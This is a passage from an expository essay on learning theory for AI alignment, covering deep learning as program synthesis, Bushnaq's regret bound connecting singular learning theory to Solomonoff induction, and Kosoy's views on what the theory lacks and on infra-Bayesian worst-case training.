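Zach Furman makes the related argument in *Deep learning as program synthesis* that deep learning is a feasible way to search for simple programs built from reusable parts. One of Furman's examples is a small transformer that learns to add numbers modulo 113. It first memorizes its training examples, then develops a general method that places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Another example is an image classifier that detects dog heads by combining detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Researchers have also trained the same architecture on real labels and,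 separately, on random ones. It generalized well from the real labels but only memorized the random ones, as we would expect if training finds a simple program when one exists and otherwise stores a long list of labels.

Furman presents this as a hypothesis and describes two large gaps in it. Programs are discrete but a network's parameters vary continuously, so nobody can yet say exactly which program a given network contains. It is also unclear how gradient descent could find good programs so quickly when every known method of searching through all programs is impractically slow.

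Gradient descent cannot find every simple program. Suppose the task is to determine whether 10 particular bits of a 100-bit input contain an odd number of 1s. A Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power that considered only rules of this type could identify the 10 bits from about 50 examples. A participant in the discussion of Furman's essay reported that networks need close to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, steps.

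This difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning makes networks worse approximations to an ideal learner, but it may make them more useful to Kosoy. A frugal prior must exclude some hypotheses that are simple to describe but infeasible to use. The functions that gradient descent fails to learn are a clue to which ones, and a theory of the ideal Bayesian posterior alone would omit it.

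Even a complete account of a transformer's preferences might not meet the planning requirement. A language model predicts, and a prior that worked well for prediction could include many worlds that are much easier to predict than to plan in. For example, given a map of 100 towns, calculating the length of any route is trivial, but finding the shortest route that visits every town is very hard in general.

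### Bushnaq's bound for changing distributions

Lucius Bushnaq, of the interpretability company Goodfire, has connected SLT to Solomonoff induction, the method AIXI uses to make predictions with computer programs. Solomonoff induction has an error bound that does not depend on where its inputs come from. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) proved a similar bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks.

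In each round, the learner sees an input, predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, then sees the label and updates. The inputs can come from one distribution for the first million rounds and another after that. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a large box of parameter settings. Its loss in each round is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits.

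Let w* be any parameter setting in the box, and let W be the set of all settings that make almost the same predictions as w*, meaning that the log₂ of every predicted probability differs by at most ε on every input. If W fills a fraction v of the box, then C = log₂(1/v) is the number of bits needed to specify w* to within the tolerance ε. The proof has four steps.

1. By the rules of probability, the learner's total loss over N rounds is −log₂ P. Here P is the probability that a setting gives to the whole sequence of labels, averaged over the box.
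2. P is at least as large as the part of this average that comes from W.
3. Each setting in W gives every label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it, and so gives the whole sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* does.
4. Since W fills a fraction v of the box, P is at least v · 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives to the sequence. Taking logarithms gives

learner's total loss ≤ total loss of w* + C + Nε.

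Suppose C is 1,000 bits when ε is 0.001. Over 100,000 rounds, the learner loses at most 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 bits more than w*, or 0.011 bits per round. Over a million rounds, it loses at most 2,000 bits more, or 0.002 bits per round.

Bushnaq states the result for labels that come from a fixed random process, but none of the steps uses that assumption, so the bound also holds if an adversary picks the labels. It is in effect a regret bound for prediction with w* as the benchmark, and w* does not have to be correct. An SLT-style calculation therefore leads to the kind of guarantee that Kosoy wants, even in a nonrealizable problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that learning theorists already understand nonrealizable prediction well, which limits how much this helps her. The hard case is an agent whose actions affect what happens next.

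Because the bound limits only total loss, it also allows serious errors when the distribution changes. Suppose a learner has seen a million training strings in the bracket task and gives Nested 1,000 times the probability of Equal-Count, but Equal-Count is right. It will be almost certain that the first ambiguous string is invalid. It loses about 10 bits on that string, then switches to Equal-Count and does well. The theorem guarantees that the learner recovers with little total loss as long as some w* does well both before and after the change. It does not guarantee that a network will cope if its developers stop training it before the change, or that the learner will get the first unfamiliar case right, and in a world with traps that first mistake might be irreversible.

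C is closely related to the volume that defines the learning coefficient. SLT researchers consider all parameters whose average loss on the training distribution is within ε of the best. W is stricter because its members must agree with w* on every possible input. If w* is exactly right, W cannot be larger than the SLT set, so C is at least as large as the SLT measure of complexity. Bushnaq guesses that C would usually be smaller, but this seems to be a slip. Bushnaq leaves open whether C grows in proportion to log(1/ε), as the SLT quantity does, and whether researchers could estimate C by sampling.

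### Whether networks favour short programs

The bound holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, so, like Watanabe's general theorems, it cannot explain why neural networks do better than other models. To explain that, we would need to know which functions have a low C for a given architecture.

In an earlier sketch, Bushnaq hoped to show that Bayesian learning on a transformer is a form of Solomonoff induction with limited time and memory. The learning coefficient λ would then roughly measure program length. Murfet objected that program length and λ enter the theory in different places. Solomonoff induction has a countable list of programs, and their lengths matter because they determine the prior. In a network with continuous parameters, the prior affects only the bounded terms of the free energy, while λ multiplies log n. The sketch did not show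 that the λ log n term was related to program length.

Bushnaq replied that a preference for short programs can come from the architecture. If a network simulates a computer and stores the program in some of its parameters, a shorter program leaves more parameters free to take any value, so it fills more of the parameter space, even if the prior over parameters is uniform. Murfet agreed that unused code has this effect, which he had studied with James Clift and James Wallbridge. But he argued that program length gives only an upper limit on λ, because a solution that corrects its own errors can have a lower λ than its length suggests. Bushnaq accepted that identifying λ with program length had been misleading, and later wrote that the sketch contained many mistakes. Another critic doubted that any such result would explain deep learning, because real networks learn by gradient descent, not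 Bayesian updating.

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq splits the remaining question into two conjectures. The first is that a learner using programs with limited time and memory can predict about as well as any network, with an extra loss equal to the length of a program that describes the architecture. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a computer can simulate a network. The second is that a Bayesian learner using networks can predict about as well as any such program, again with a fixed extra loss. This is probably false for many architectures, including polynomials if they count as an architecture.

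It might hold for networks that can simulate a general-purpose computer, such as transformers that write out their reasoning step by step. But Bushnaq found even this harder to prove than expected, because the unused parameters must not affect the calculation, whatever their values. The attempted proofs kept giving a complexity larger than the program's length.

If both conjectures held for transformers, replacing programs with networks would be much like changing the programming language. Kosoy would then have good reason to think transformers meet her requirement of favouring simple hypotheses. She would still need to show that a feasible algorithm can learn with that prior, since exact Bayesian learning on a large network is infeasible.

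### What Kosoy thinks SLT is missing

Kosoy reviewed Timaeus's plan for developmental interpretability and called it one of the most interesting agendas in alignment. She liked that it addressed deep learning directly with a powerful mathematical tool and balanced theory with experiment. She also thought it might work well with the LTA.

Kosoy's main reservation about the plan's emphasis was that it centred on phase transitions rather than generalization, which she considered more important. Developers need to know under what conditions an alignment method will generalize correctly, or at least avoid a catastrophic failure. She also suggested that a sufficiently universal theory of generalization might be useful in her own programme. Human values produce behaviour through a learning process, so such a theory might help researchers infer those values from behaviour.

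She then named two missing pieces. The first is how ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, relates to SGD or another feasible algorithm. She speculated that some geometric quantity might determine how long a feasible algorithm needs, just as the learning coefficient helps determine how much data a Bayesian learner needs. The second is an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models. This might explain why transformers work so well, or connect their learning coefficients to a measure of simplicity that we have independent reasons to value.

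Kosoy wrote that SLT would become "the theory for understanding deep learning and maybe learning in general" if researchers found both the missing link to feasible algorithms and what is special about neural networks' architecture. They have made some progress. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's theory of SGD addresses the link to algorithms, though only within one region of parameter space. Bushnaq's conjecture that networks can match programs addresses the architecture, but it is unproven.

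Kosoy would need these same results to test her suggestion about transformers. She wants a prior that favours simple hypotheses, which requires an explanation of what the architecture favours. She also wants to use that prior with feasible computation, which requires a theory of feasible learning. On this question, SLT researchers could make progress on Kosoy's design problem without changing their own aims. That progress would not solve the problem of traps, and a network's prior would still be a single probability distribution over functions, not a collection of credal sets.

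### Infra-Bayesian changes to network training

Ideas could also move from the LTA to neural networks. The researcher who expected any competitive infra-Bayesian system to be a cautiously fine-tuned language model suggested that developers would leave pretraining alone, because it already produces a good general predictor and the researcher could not see how infra-Bayesianism would improve it. Developers would instead change the loss function, the optimizer or the software around the model during the later stage that trains it to act as an agent.

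As a simple illustration, suppose developers have three estimates of the reward for each action.

| Action | Estimated rewards | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

Training on the average would favour A, while training on the worst case would favour B. Training on the worst case borrows the maximin rule, but not the regret bounds. Kosoy's proofs require at least one hypothesis to be true, and they apply to algorithms that track which hypotheses remain plausible. Three reward estimates might all be wrong in the same way, and gradient descent might not find the policy with the best worst case. The researcher cited some of Michael Cohen's work as an existing example of this kind of borrowing.

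Another participant thought this showed too little imagination. Developers might instead build an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world, without rewarding whole chains of reasoning. This would be closer to the agents in Kosoy's theory, and perhaps easier to inspect. The first researcher answered that such a system would be hard to bring up to the level of language models quickly, and might well be less transparent.

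Kosoy declined to discuss practical shortcuts of this kind in public because she thought the information could be dangerous, so it is hard to judge how much she believes they could achieve. If developers trained a language model on worst-case rewards, they would still have to find out whether it had become cautious in general or had only learned to act cautiously in situations like those in its training. They could not learn this from the infra-Bayesian theorems, because the answer depends on what that particular network has learned. They would need SLT or some other way of studying the network itself.
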